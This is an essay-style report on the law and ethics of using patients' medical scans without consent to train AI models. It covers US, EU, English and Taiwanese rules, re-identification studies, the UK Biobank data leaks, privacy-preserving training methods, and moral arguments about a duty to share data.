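The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, has separate conditions for a waiver of consent. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* sets out the four that applied before 2018. The revised rule added another, about identifiable data. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has since adopted the same five for the research it oversees, according to its final rule on omb.report. An ethics board considering the 500,000 X-rays would have to find that:

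1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. The scans are already over, so the main danger is a leak. A board would probably accept that good security makes the risk minimal. The comparison is with the risks of daily life, and boards have to decide whose. UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, a university policy, uses the life of an average person, so researchers there can't argue that very sick patients face greater dangers every day anyway.

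2. The research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver. This is much easier to show for X-rays from 2010 than for new ones.

3. The research could not practicably be carried out without identifiable information. That is true of the matching but not of the training. A board could therefore let a small team use names to find the deaths, and insist that the team remove them before anyone trains a model.

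4. The waiver will not adversely affect the patients' rights and welfare. If patients have a right to decide who uses their X-rays, every waiver affects that right. If they have no such right, the condition is easy to meet. A board can't apply this condition without first taking a view on the moral question.

5. Patients will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate. The hospital could publish a description of the project and its results, although many of the patients would not live to read it.

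Consent bias could be grounds for meeting the second condition. The committee that advises HHS on research ethics has treated damage to a study's scientific validity as a reason to find research impracticable without a waiver, but not mere inconvenience. An American hospital could therefore argue that asking for consent would lose the sickest patients and spoil the model. Since 2013, that argument alone has not been enough under the Declaration of Helsinki.

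HIPAA has its own conditions for waiving authorization, which overlap with the conditions for waiving consent but focus on privacy. Researchers must have a plan to protect identifiers and destroy them as early as they can, and must promise in writing not to reuse the information or pass it on, with narrow exceptions. The same board can rule on both waivers.

Many projects don't have to meet the Common Rule's five conditions. The rule exempts some research on existing records when HIPAA already regulates the research, and it doesn't cover research on data that the investigators can't readily trace to a person. It also doesn't cover privately funded research, unless the institution chooses to apply it or another federal rule requires it. A company that pays a hospital for de-identified X-rays may therefore not need an ethics board's approval, although the patients are in the same position as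 those in a government-funded study.

### How American law treats the patients who died

The Common Rule covers only living people, because HHS's text defines a human subject as a living individual. HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death but has a separate, easier route for research on the dead. The researcher must tell the hospital that the research is only on people who have died and that the information is necessary, and must provide proof of the deaths if the hospital asks. Nobody has to weigh the risks against the benefits or decide whether asking relatives would have been practicable.

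The law therefore gives the least protection to the patients who supply the "died" labels in the training set. This makes some sense, because a dead person can't lose a job or insurance over a leaked record. But the leak could still reveal something the patient had kept from their family, and the parents at Alder Hey were distressed by what the hospital had done to their dead children, who could no longer be harmed.

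In a project like this one, the difference may be smaller in practice. Before the matching, the hospital doesn't know which patients have died, and the same file contains hundreds of thousands of X-rays of survivors, so the safeguards a board requires for the survivors will usually cover everyone. The difference is more serious if researchers ask only for the X-rays of people already known to be dead, perhaps to add more deaths to a collection whose living patients all consented.

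### What a patient has to show in court

Patients can't sue a hospital under HIPAA because Congress left its enforcement to officials, so Matt Dinerstein sued under state law. According to the 2020 opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, the university's hospital had given Google the records of all its adult patients from January 2010 to June 2016. The hospital and Google wanted to predict future medical events and reduce readmissions, so the project resembled outcome-based training on scans, but it used written records instead.

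Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), a summary of the appeal, reports that the hospital had removed direct identifiers but kept dates, and that its agreement with Google prohibited the company from identifying anyone. Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, had signed a form on admission acknowledging that researchers might use his records and that he would not be paid.

The first court dismissed the case because it found no valid legal claim. In July 2023 the federal appeals court also ruled against Dinerstein, but for a different reason, which was that he had no standing. To sue in an American federal court, a person has to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Dinerstein offered several:

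- **Loss of privacy.** The judges held that handing over records without direct identifiers did not by itself injure him.
- **The danger that Google would identify him.** Dinerstein argued that Google could combine the dates in his record with location data from his phone. The judges thought this too speculative, because Google had promised not to do it and he had not claimed that it had tried.
- **A broken promise.** He said that the hospital had promised confidentiality. Even if it had broken a contract, the judges replied, a breach that does no further harm is not enough.
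- **Money.** He argued that he had overpaid for care that was supposed to include confidentiality, and that the hospital had profited from his record. He could not show that he had lost anything, and the hospital's gain was not his loss.

The appeals court decided only that Dinerstein lacked standing to sue, not whether the hospital had acted lawfully, so the case is weak support for research without consent. A patient with evidence that a company had identified him might get further, but an ordinary patient would probably struggle to obtain such evidence, since the company holds the data and the patient doesn't know what it does with them. State courts have their own rules on standing and might hear a similar claim. The family of a patient who had died would face another obstacle, because in most states a person's claim for invasion of privacy can't arise after death.

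### Radiology data in unapproved AI tools at Weill Cornell

All of these routes require somebody to check the project before it starts. Some people at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York skipped that step. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak) describes a notice that the institution published on 5 November 2026. According to the notice, unnamed individuals had put radiology patients' information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission, which violated the institution's privacy policies.

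The information included medical record numbers, the numbers radiology departments use to track images, dates and times of service, and diagnoses. It did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. These data are not anonymous under HIPAA, because record numbers and exact dates are both on the safe harbor list of identifiers. They also do not qualify as a limited data set, which may contain the dates but not the record numbers.

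In its notice, Weill Cornell cites its own policies and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. However, it published the notice 60 days after discovering the incident on 6 September. HIPAA gives hospitals at most 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their information, so Weill Cornell probably treated the incident as a breach. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and said it had found no sign of misuse or of access by outsiders.

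The same people might have been able to do much the same research legally by replacing the record numbers with random codes and applying for a waiver, or by using a limited data set with an agreement covering the AI tool. Because they did neither, the patients lacked the protections meant to make up for not being asked, such as a limit on who receives the data and a promise to delete them.

### The European Union's two systems

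The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as consent or scientific research. To rely on the research exception, a hospital needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data, so the hospital is not barred from using an X-ray for research merely because it was taken to investigate a cough.

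The research exception depends partly on national law, so what the hospital may do without consent varies by country. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets hospitals do research on their own patients' records without consent, but generally prohibits them from passing identifiable records to others. A German hospital would therefore find it easier to train a model with its own machine-learning team than through an outside company.

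European law protects coded data more than American law does. Coded X-rays are still personal data for a hospital that keeps the key. They may not be personal data for a company that has no realistic way of identifying anyone, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in a case about a bank's shareholders and creditors. Living patients have a right to be told about new uses of their data. They can also object to research for reasons specific to their situation, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

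In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would write the relative test for personal data into the GDPR and make clear that research can also serve a commercial interest. The most important change for a hospital with 500,000 old X-rays is that it would no longer have to inform every patient about new research if doing so took disproportionate effort.

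The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, but it lets each country make its own rules. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. France allows research on dead patients' records, including their death certificates, unless they refused in writing while alive, so the records of patients who never knew they could refuse can still be used.

The second system is the European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025. It requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. A researcher applies to a national body for a permit, works on the data in a secure environment, and may take out only anonymous results. The Regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums.

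Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. An opt-out applies only to permits issued after it, and countries may override it for certain public-interest purposes. It also doesn't automatically stop a hospital's own researchers from studying the hospital's archive under national law.

The Regulation has separate timetables for care and for research. By March 2031, hospitals must be able to exchange images across borders for a patient's treatment. The research rules apply earlier, from March 2029, to death registers and to health records, including the images in them. They extend to data from clinical trials and research cohorts in March 2031. Until March 2029, a European hospital that wants to link X-rays to deaths has to rely on the GDPR and its country's own law.

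### England's duty of confidentiality

An English hospital must comply with both data protection law, which is much like the GDPR, and the common-law duty of confidentiality. Under that duty, a doctor may not pass on what a patient tells them in confidence unless the patient consents or there is some other legal justification. Complying with data protection law does not remove this duty.

Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the duty of confidentiality to be set aside for medical purposes, including research. The hospital applies to the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, made up of doctors, researchers and members of the public. The hospital has to show that the project is in the public interest and that there is no practicable alternative, such as asking for consent or using anonymous data. Under the Act, the authority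 must consider cost and the available technology when deciding what is practicable, so an English hospital can cite the cost of tracing 500,000 people more openly than an American one can.

For this project, the hospital would need section 251 approval to send confidential details outside the care team for matching. It would normally have to leave out anyone who had registered a national data opt-out, which lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. However, the opt-out does not apply to anonymous data, so a training set could still include the X-ray of someone who had opted out if their care team removed the identifiers first.

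England protects dead patients' information better than the other systems do. Its data protection law covers only the living, but a tribunal held in 2007 that the duty of confidentiality survives the patient's death, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews applications to use dead patients' records. A patient's national data opt-out also stays in force after death. The opt-out service began in May 2018, so if the man with the cough had been an English patient who died in 2019, he would have had about a year to opt out.

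### Taiwan's database and the right to leave it

Taiwan's single public health insurer has a database that covers almost the whole population. For years the insurer gave researchers access without patients' permission or any way to opt out. It relied on a research exception in the data protection law, according to The Diplomat's *How Asia's Digital Governance Beacon Balances Data Privacy and the Public Good* (2022).

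In August 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the research exception, but ruled that the law violated the constitution by failing to provide for proper oversight of the database and by giving people no way to stop the use of their data. The court gave the government three years to fix both problems. It did not require researchers to ask for consent first, so on its reading the constitution gives people only a right to refuse.

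The legislature missed the deadline. The insurer issued interim guidelines in August 2025 so that people could opt out anyway, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Asia Insurance Review's *Taiwan* (2025) lists medical imaging and pathology reports as one of four categories that people could withdraw. The legislature passed a full law in December 2025, and it took effect on 10 August 2026, according to 東森美洲電視's *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026).

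Taiwan's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2025, English text) covers data that the insurer holds, so a hospital studying only its own archive would have to follow other rules. To use the insurer's records to learn what happened to its patients, the hospital would have to submit a plan to a review committee, at least half of whose members come from outside government. Its researchers would then have to work at a designated secure site. Using the data without approval carries a fine of up to NT$10 million (about US$300,000). Researchers who already held copies had to destroy them, unless they worked for a government agency that needed the data for its legal duties.

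The Act prohibits applications for commercial profit, and companies can't apply on their own behalf. But if the research produces industrial benefits within 15 years of the application, the applicant has to pay a share into the national insurance fund. Patients as a group received no such return in the cases of Lacks and Moore. Results leaving the secure site must not contain anything that identifies a person, directly or indirectly. This is a difficulty for model builders, because the committee would have to decide whether the weights of a trained network meet that standard.

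After the law took effect, people had 30 days to opt out before new research applications could go ahead. Under the Act, anyone who did nothing "shall be deemed to have consented". An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) criticised the assumptions that people should take part by default and that letting them opt out is enough to respect their autonomy. People can still opt out after the 30 days, but this does not undo earlier uses of their data, and government agencies can still get the data to carry out their legal duties.

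Parents can opt out for young children, and guardians for adults in their care. The Act gives relatives no equivalent right to opt out for someone who has died, and Taiwan's general data protection law covers only living people. People in Taiwan could first opt out in August 2025. Most of the patients who died within ten years of a scan from 2016 or earlier had died before then.

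## Whether a scan can be made anonymous

Before a hospital gives a patient's chest X-ray to people training a model, it has to remove identifying details from the file, the image and the information stored with them. It has to leave the ribs, lungs and heart visible because the model learns from them, but their shapes differ from person to person, much as faces do.

### What de-identification removes

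Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM, which puts a header in front of each image. The header has fields for the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, the date of the scan and the scanner's serial number. Software can blank or replace these fields fairly reliably, although manufacturers add fields of their own and staff sometimes type a name into a comments box.

Text inside the picture is harder to remove. Some machines print the patient's name onto the image, so cleaning the header leaves it in place. Programs can search for lettering and black it out, but even a small error rate can leave names in a large archive. If 50,000 images carry a name and the program finds 99.9% of them, 50 images still show one. In 2017 Google and the NIH cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication because the images still contained personal information.

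Head scans also record the shape of the face. Software can blur or cut away the face, a process researchers call defacing. As a precaution, UK Biobank gives researchers only defaced brain MRI scans by default, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). It also withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, and gives a participant's location only to the nearest square kilometre or, where few people live, to a ten-kilometre square.

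### Matching a face to an MRI scan

Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested whether software could match head MRI scans that had not been defaced to photographs of the people scanned. They recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had had a head MRI within the previous three months, and photographed each from five angles. A program rebuilt each face from the scan and made ten photograph-like pictures of it. The team then used Microsoft's face-recognition software to rank the 84 rebuilt faces by similarity to each volunteer's photographs.

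The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%). Random guessing would have found the right scan for about one volunteer. An earlier study using software from 2008 matched only 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans.

An attacker would need a head scan that shows the face and a photograph with a name attached. Such photographs are easy to find on social media. The experiment was easier than a real attack because the software chose among only 84 faces, which always included the right one. In a collection of 50,000 scans, many more people would look alike, and the person in the photograph might not be among them.

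Defacing makes the attack harder, but Schwarz and colleagues say it may not fully prevent identification. They also say researchers rarely do it, because it can make brain measurements less accurate. According to the Mayo Clinic, where the team worked, researchers usually have to sign an agreement before they receive the scans, promising not to identify anyone, but this does not protect patients from someone who breaks the agreement.

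### Matching two X-rays of the same chest

A chest X-ray doesn't show the face, but someone who has another X-ray of the same chest can still use it to identify the patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained a network to judge whether two images came from the same person, then tested it on 100,000 pairs from other patients.

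The network recognised 46,434 of the 50,000 pairs of X-rays from the same person (93%) and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs from different people (1.8%), with an AUC of 0.994. A version set to match more readily recognised 97% of same-person pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken 12 years apart. New diseases that appeared between the two X-rays made almost no difference to recognition. Heat maps suggested that the network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, which a hospital can't blur without ruining the X-ray.

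At a false-match rate of 1.8%, an attacker who compared one X-ray with all 112,120 would get about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works better. In a separate test, the most similar image came from the same patient 99.6% of the time, and up to 94.4% of the time in collections the network had not trained on. These figures apply when the patient has another X-ray in the collection; otherwise, the top-ranked image will be someone else's.

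Using methods borrowed from face recognition, Liang (2023) also found in *X-ray Recognition* that a network could tell whether two chest X-rays belonged to the same patient, so the result doesn't depend on one team's design.

To find the man with the cough, an attacker would need another chest X-ray with his name on it. An employee at a second hospital, an insurer, or a thief who had broken into a clinic's archive might have one. Such a person would already know something about his health, but would also learn whatever the collection stores with the matching image, such as his later diagnoses. They could also match his X-rays across two "anonymous" collections, one with his diagnoses and the other with his postcode, and combine the facts.

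### How a few ordinary facts can single someone out

An attacker may be able to identify a patient without an image. Suppose a collection covers 500,000 patients from five hospitals, each with one X-ray taken over a ten-year period. A former colleague of the man knows which hospital he went to and when, and an obituary gives his age and date of death. The table shows how many patients match these facts if the file is detailed and if the hospital has made it less precise, assuming that patients are spread evenly across hospitals and dates and that the facts are unrelated to each other.

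| Fact | Detailed file | Patients who fit | Vaguer file | Patients who fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Named | 100,000 | Left out | 500,000 |
| Date of X-ray | Month | 833 | Year | 50,000 |
| Age | 60 (2% of patients) | 17 | 60 to 64 (10%) | 5,000 |
| Survival | Died in the tenth year (2%) | 1 or 2 | Died in the tenth year (2%) | 100 |

In the detailed file, 16 other patients match the man on hospital, month and age. Each has a 2% chance of having died in the same year after the X-ray as he did, so the chance that none of them did is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The colleague has probably found him, with the help of the same outcome label that makes the data useful for training.

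In the vaguer file, 100 records match what the colleague knows, so the colleague has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Privacy researchers call this kind of protection k-anonymity. If every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the facts an attacker knows, the attacker has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right one. The protection fails if the attacker knows something else that sets the record apart. If the colleague also knew that the man had had heart surgery, and only one of the 100 X-rays showed surgical wires, the colleague could identify his.

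Hiding details in the file, such as the hospital and the scanner, also makes it harder to check the model for shortcuts. A sensible compromise is to train the model on a sparse file and let a smaller team use the detailed file to check the model.

*The Guardian* showed in 2026 that this kind of matching works on real data. A UK Biobank volunteer gave the newspaper some details of her health, and it used them to find her in data that researchers had accidentally put online. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had supplied the details herself. That is fair in her case, but a former spouse or an employer may know similar details about someone who has not agreed to be found.

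### What a trained model keeps

A hospital might delete the scans after training and keep only the model. The model's weights can still hold traces of memorised images, particularly unusual ones and those repeated many times in training, even though the weights contain no pictures in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a mortality model predicts a 10% risk of death for most people with X-rays like the man's, but 85% for him. The model may have memorised his X-ray along with the label "died". Someone who has his X-ray and can query the model could then suspect that he was in the training set. This kind of attack is called membership inference. If the training set came from a general hospital's archive, his presence in it reveals little more than that he was once a patient there, but if it included only patients with HIV, it would reveal his diagnosis.

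Recovering the image itself from such a model is much harder, because it returns only one number for each scan. Models that produce images or text are riskier, since they can sometimes reproduce a training example almost exactly. UK Biobank's committee thought there was "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data. It reported no case of this happening but called for an urgent review.

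Memorisation also makes opting out less effective. A hospital can delete a scan when a patient objects, but it can't easily remove the scan's effect on the model's weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that scan.

### The UK Biobank exposures

UK Biobank's recent history shows how often data leak from a well-run research organisation. From 2012, it let approved researchers download participants' de-identified data once their institutions had signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete them when the project ended.

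A few researchers accidentally published participants' data along with their computer code, which journals often require them to post online. Collins says UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022 and more later. It responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code and daily searches of the sites where researchers post it. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer quoted an Oxford researcher's count of 198 known exposures since the previous summer. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, did not confirm the number but agreed that it was high. He said most of the breaches were "not very significant".

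UK Biobank learned of a more serious exposure in April 2026, when an anonymous researcher reported that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings, which offered tables of health information rather than scans. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data did not include names, addresses or telephone numbers. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone had bought anything.

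Nobody had hacked UK Biobank. Since 2024 it had required most researchers to work on its own online platform, which stopped them downloading the original data files. They could still download their results, and no one checked what the result files contained. According to UK Biobank, the sellers altered participants' records so that they could download them as results. Two of the three listings involved people, a postgraduate and a temporary employee, who were not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. The source of the third is still unclear. UK Biobank's account of all three relies heavily on what the Chinese hospitals told it, which it can't independently verify.

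The contracts also left UK Biobank unable to get its data back. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Vallance warned that old downloads could keep appearing for sale. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that oversight of researchers has to continue for as long as they hold the data, rather than end with checks before they get access.

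These volunteers had agreed to let researchers around the world use their data, and UK Biobank wrote to them about the leak. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. If an archive collected without consent leaked, the hospital would have to write to people who had never heard of the research.

### Keeping the data in one place

A secure data environment would have prevented most of these exposures. Researchers log in to a controlled computer system, analyse the data there and take away only results that have passed a check, known as an airlock. Vallance told the Lords that probably every comparable British collection except UK Biobank already worked this way.

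UK Biobank's platform cost £20 million to set up. The charity estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. A shared platform may also lack the specialised software that imaging researchers need. Imaging researchers abroad raised this objection when UK Biobank moved its data onto the platform, and the charity began granting exemptions. About 200 institutions may still hold downloaded data under these exemptions.

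When UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April after the leak, it shut out all its researchers and stopped their analyses halfway through. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads, and gave every project six extra months. The reopening was delayed, and Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that in late October UK Biobank was still waiting for government approval, although an outside security firm had cleared the platform. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the reopening as staged.

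For outcome-trained models, the hardest decision at the airlock is whether to release the model itself. A table of average death rates is easy to check, but no one can tell by reading several million weights whether the model has memorised a patient's data. The safest rule is to keep the model inside too and let hospitals send it scans, but then every hospital using it depends on that one system.

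### Sending the model to the data

In federated learning, the scans never leave the hospitals. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and returns the changed weights. The server averages these weights and sends out the result for another round.

If the hospitals return their changes to the model after every small step, and the server weights them by the number of patients, the calculation is essentially the same as training on one combined archive, so accuracy need not suffer. But sending millions of parameters after every step is slow, so hospitals usually train for longer between rounds. Their copies of the model then diverge, especially if their patients or scanners differ, and the average may be worse than a model trained on pooled data.

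Federated learning removes the single archive that a thief could copy, and it avoids the export fees and some of the legal negotiations that held up Nightingale. But it doesn't make the model anonymous, because the weight changes that a hospital sends back are calculated from its patients' scans, and an attacker who intercepts those changes can sometimes work out what the scans looked like. Each hospital still has to use its patients' names to link them to a death register. The model's shortcuts are also harder to find, because nobody can look at all the images together.

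### Adding noise

Differential privacy addresses the problem of memorisation directly. It adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way if any one patient's record were missing. For a training method *M*, two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one patient, and any set of possible models *S*, the requirement is:

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

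The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε is safer. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the man was in the training set. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) sure that he was. This limit is 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.97% when it is 8. At 8 the guarantee means very little, although a real attacker might not get close to the limit. Patients therefore need to know ε to judge how much protection a developer's claim of "differential privacy" guarantees.

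At each training step, the software calculates how each patient's scan would change the model's weights, shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, sums the changes and adds noise to the total. Suppose the limit is 1, the typical size of the noise is 10, and a step uses 10,000 scans. If 1,000 of them show an enlarged heart and all change the weights in the same direction, their combined change can be as large as 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. If five show a rare tumour, their combined change is at most 5, which is smaller than the noise.

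The model therefore loses the most accuracy on rare diseases and small groups of patients. This is a serious drawback for models trained on deaths. The CXR-risk development group included only about 100 deaths among Hispanic participants, by the estimate given earlier. Noise strong enough to hide any one of those patients would also hide much of what the model could learn from those deaths. More data help because the signal grows while the noise stays the same size, but protecting patients this way requires collecting scans from more people.

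### Replacing the patients with artificial ones

Researchers can also train a network to generate artificial X-rays and release those instead of the real ones. The artificial images don't depict real patients unless the generator reproduces X-rays it memorised during training. Checking for near-copies helps, and training the generator with differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee, with the drawback already described.

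Artificial images are less useful for outcome labels than for reader labels. A generator can learn what a collapsed lung looks like and produce thousands of examples. But a model trained on artificial X-rays can find a sign that nobody has noticed only if the generator has reproduced that sign in the right proportion of the images labelled "died". The generator also cannot add information about deaths, so if only ten patients with a certain sign died, a million artificial X-rays would still be based on those ten deaths. Artificial images are good for writing and testing software before a team applies to use the real archive.

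### How likely harm is

The fourth premise is that the risk to each patient is small. For a patient to be harmed, someone has to get hold of the data, want to identify a person in them, succeed, and then use what they learn to harm that person. The UK Biobank exposures show that getting hold of the data is fairly common when researchers can download them. The experiments show that someone with the right photograph, X-ray or set of facts can identify a patient. There is much less evidence on whether people want to identify patients or would use what they learned to harm them.

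UK Biobank knows of no participant identified without their cooperation, and puts the rate at under 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. That rate includes only the cases it has heard about, and an insurer or blackmailer who identified someone would have no reason to report it. UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from a tip-off, and its independent adviser thought it might never have found out otherwise. The absence of known victims is some evidence that harm is rare, but it can't support such a precise rate.

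The risk of re-identification also varies between patients. Most people's chest X-rays would interest nobody, but a politician, someone hiding from a violent partner, or a patient with a stigmatised disease has more to lose from being identified and is more likely to have an enemy who would try to identify them.

The premise that a scan can be made anonymous is reasonable for scans that stay in a secure data environment with few facts attached, because outsiders would have to get past several barriers to learn very little. It is much weaker for detailed files that hundreds of institutions can download. It also weakens over time, because a leaked file can't be recalled and patients can't change features that could help identify them, such as the shape of their ribs. Matching one person against obituaries and social media used to take an afternoon, but AI agents could soon do it cheaply for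 thousands of people.

UK Biobank's committee concluded that research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and proposed that several research organisations jointly commission a study that takes new AI models into account. A useful study would give a team with no inside knowledge a realistic hospital archive and a fixed budget, and count how many patients they correctly named. It would also need to record how often they named the wrong person, since wrongly linking someone to a diagnosis can harm them too.

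## The moral arguments for and against using scans without consent

If the man with the cough were alive, he could complain that nobody had asked to use his scan, even if the law allowed the project, the scans stayed in a secure system, and nobody ever traced the X-ray to him. The fifth premise is that using his scan this way wrongs no one, or that the good it does outweighs the wrong. Supporters have defended this premise by appealing to a duty to help others, to fairness, and to the idea that nobody owns medical data.

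### The duty of easy rescue

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply the same reasoning to medical records:

1. If many people can greatly benefit others by each doing something that costs them little, each of them ought to do it.
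2. Research on existing records greatly benefits others, and costs each patient only a small extra risk to their privacy.
3. So patients ought to let researchers use their records.
4. Asking for consent distorts the data and destroys some of the benefit.
5. So when the risk is minimal, researchers may use the records without asking.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that refusing to let researchers use medical records gives a patient little protection, because most data breaches would happen anyway. Their other argument, that the risk is small, is weaker. They estimate that American healthcare providers lose or expose about one record a year for every 5,000 people, or 0.02%. Road accidents injure about 0.7% of Americans a year. The 0.02% leaves out companies that manage records for hospitals, because those companies don't do research, and including them would raise it to about 0.3%. The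 estimate is also out of date, since a single attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, exposed data on about 190 million Americans.

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) replies that sharing a record is not much like saving a drowning child. The child will die unless somebody acts now. A research project may find nothing, or find something that hospitals never adopt, and there are surer ways to prevent deaths, such as giving blood. Ploug concludes that we have only an "imperfect" duty here, meaning that we ought to help others but may choose whom to help and how. Refusing to share a scan would then be no worse than giving to a famine charity instead of a cancer charity.

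Uncertainty about whether a record will be used is not a strong objection to sharing it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare sharing records to signing an organ donor card, which is worth doing even though the organs may never be used. It also doesn't matter much that there are other ways to help, because a patient who lets researchers use an old X-ray can still give blood or help in any other way. Donating money is different, since money given to one charity can't go to another.

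A more serious weakness of the argument is that the size of the benefit is uncertain. No published trial appears to have shown that patients live longer when doctors receive a mortality prediction based on a routine scan, so the duty is harder to establish for a model that predicts death from any cause than for one that predicts a preventable disease.

Even if patients have a duty to contribute their scans, others may not be entitled to enforce it. A rich man might have a duty to give to charity, but the charity is not entitled to take the money from his bank account. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that governments do enforce some contributions, such as taxes, jury service and, in some places, vaccination. But elected legislatures imposed those duties in public, whereas a committee most patients have never heard of grants a waiver of consent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues partly meet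 this objection by calling for public information campaigns and for tax-funded compensation for anyone harmed by a breach. They would also require consent for riskier studies, unless it was impracticable to get and the benefits were overwhelming.

### Fairness to earlier patients

The doctor who saw the man about his cough relied on knowledge that came from earlier patients. The argument from fairness starts there:

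1. Every patient benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients.
2. People who benefit from a shared practice ought to contribute to it.
3. Medical research needs data, and money can't replace them.
4. So patients ought to let researchers learn from their records.

Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, defend a duty of this kind in hospitals that continually study their own care. They think patients can't fulfil it by paying fees or taxes. The duty probably covers reviews of de-identified records, provided the data are secure and the project is reasonably likely to improve care. It does not cover trials of experimental devices. Hospitals' duties in return include telling patients what research is under way and working to reduce unjust inequalities in care.

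Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, assume this duty exists and ask what follows from it. Ethics boards normally waive consent only if asking for it would be impracticable. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that condition for records from public health systems, so boards could waive consent even when it would be easy to get. In exchange, boards would publish the minutes of their decisions, sponsors could not suppress results, and nobody could patent or commercialise them. They limit the proposal to public systems because taxpayers paid for those records and the records cover nearly everyone, so it doesn't directly apply to private American hospitals.

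The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objects that millions of Americans get little or nothing from medical research. Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that almost everyone benefits from vaccines and clean water, and that patients who receive more care also supply more data. Their reply is good for a country where everyone can see a doctor, but less convincing when applied to an uninsured American woman whose only record is an emergency department X-ray and who could not afford the tests a model might recommend.

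Robert Nozick raised a more general difficulty in 1974. Suppose your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and you have enjoyed listening. Nozick argued that you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never agreed to the scheme. Patients never agreed to benefit from past research either. The natural response is that giving up a day is a real burden and having an old X-ray used is not. But then the fairness argument, like the rescue argument, depends on the claim that taking part places almost no burden on patients.

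### Data that nobody owns

In 2020 the radiologist David Larson and colleagues at Stanford published an argument about scans in particular. RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out its main steps:

1. Doctors collect scans to care for a patient, and once they have done so, that purpose is complete.
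2. For any later use, neither the patient nor the hospital owns the data in the ordinary sense.
3. Patients, hospitals and developers all have a duty to help make the data benefit future patients.
4. So hospitals should share de-identified scans for research, without asking for consent and without selling them.

Patients would not necessarily be able to opt out. Anyone who received the scans would have to give their name and promise not to identify patients. They would also have to report any scan that accidentally revealed a patient's identity, such as a CT scan showing a necklace with the patient's name on it.

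Even if nobody owns the data, it doesn't follow that researchers may use them. If a friend tells you a secret, nobody owns it, but you still shouldn't pass it on. A doctor's duty of confidentiality doesn't depend on ownership either. Larson and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that researchers look "through" the data at disease in general, not "at" the individual patient. That is a fair description of training, in which software adjusts a model's weights and nobody needs to study a particular patient's X-ray. It is less true of record linkage, in which someone uses a patient's name to look up their death.

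### Harm to groups, and the wish to be asked

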